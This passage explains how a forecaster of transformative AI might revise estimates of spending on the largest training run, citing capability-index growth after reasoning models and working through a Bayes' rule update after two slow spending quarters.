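AI capabilities could also keep improving without larger training runs. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. If the index kept rising at that pace while spending on the largest run stalled, the forecaster would need to add a break to the spending trend, but the forecast date of transformative AI might not change much. The forecaster would also have to reconsider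 whether the cost of a single run is the right input.

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. In the illustrative distribution, a break in 2027 has a probability of 20%. Suppose that two slow quarters in a row have a 60% chance of occurring if that break happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, since spending can rise unevenly when large contracts begin. After observing them, the probability of the break is

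(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If the other break years keep their relative probabilities, the median cost of the largest run in 2032 falls from $12 billion to $5 billion, and the 90th percentile falls from about $200 billion to $75 billion. A high-spending path remains possible, because the late opening of a large data centre could also cause two slow quarters.
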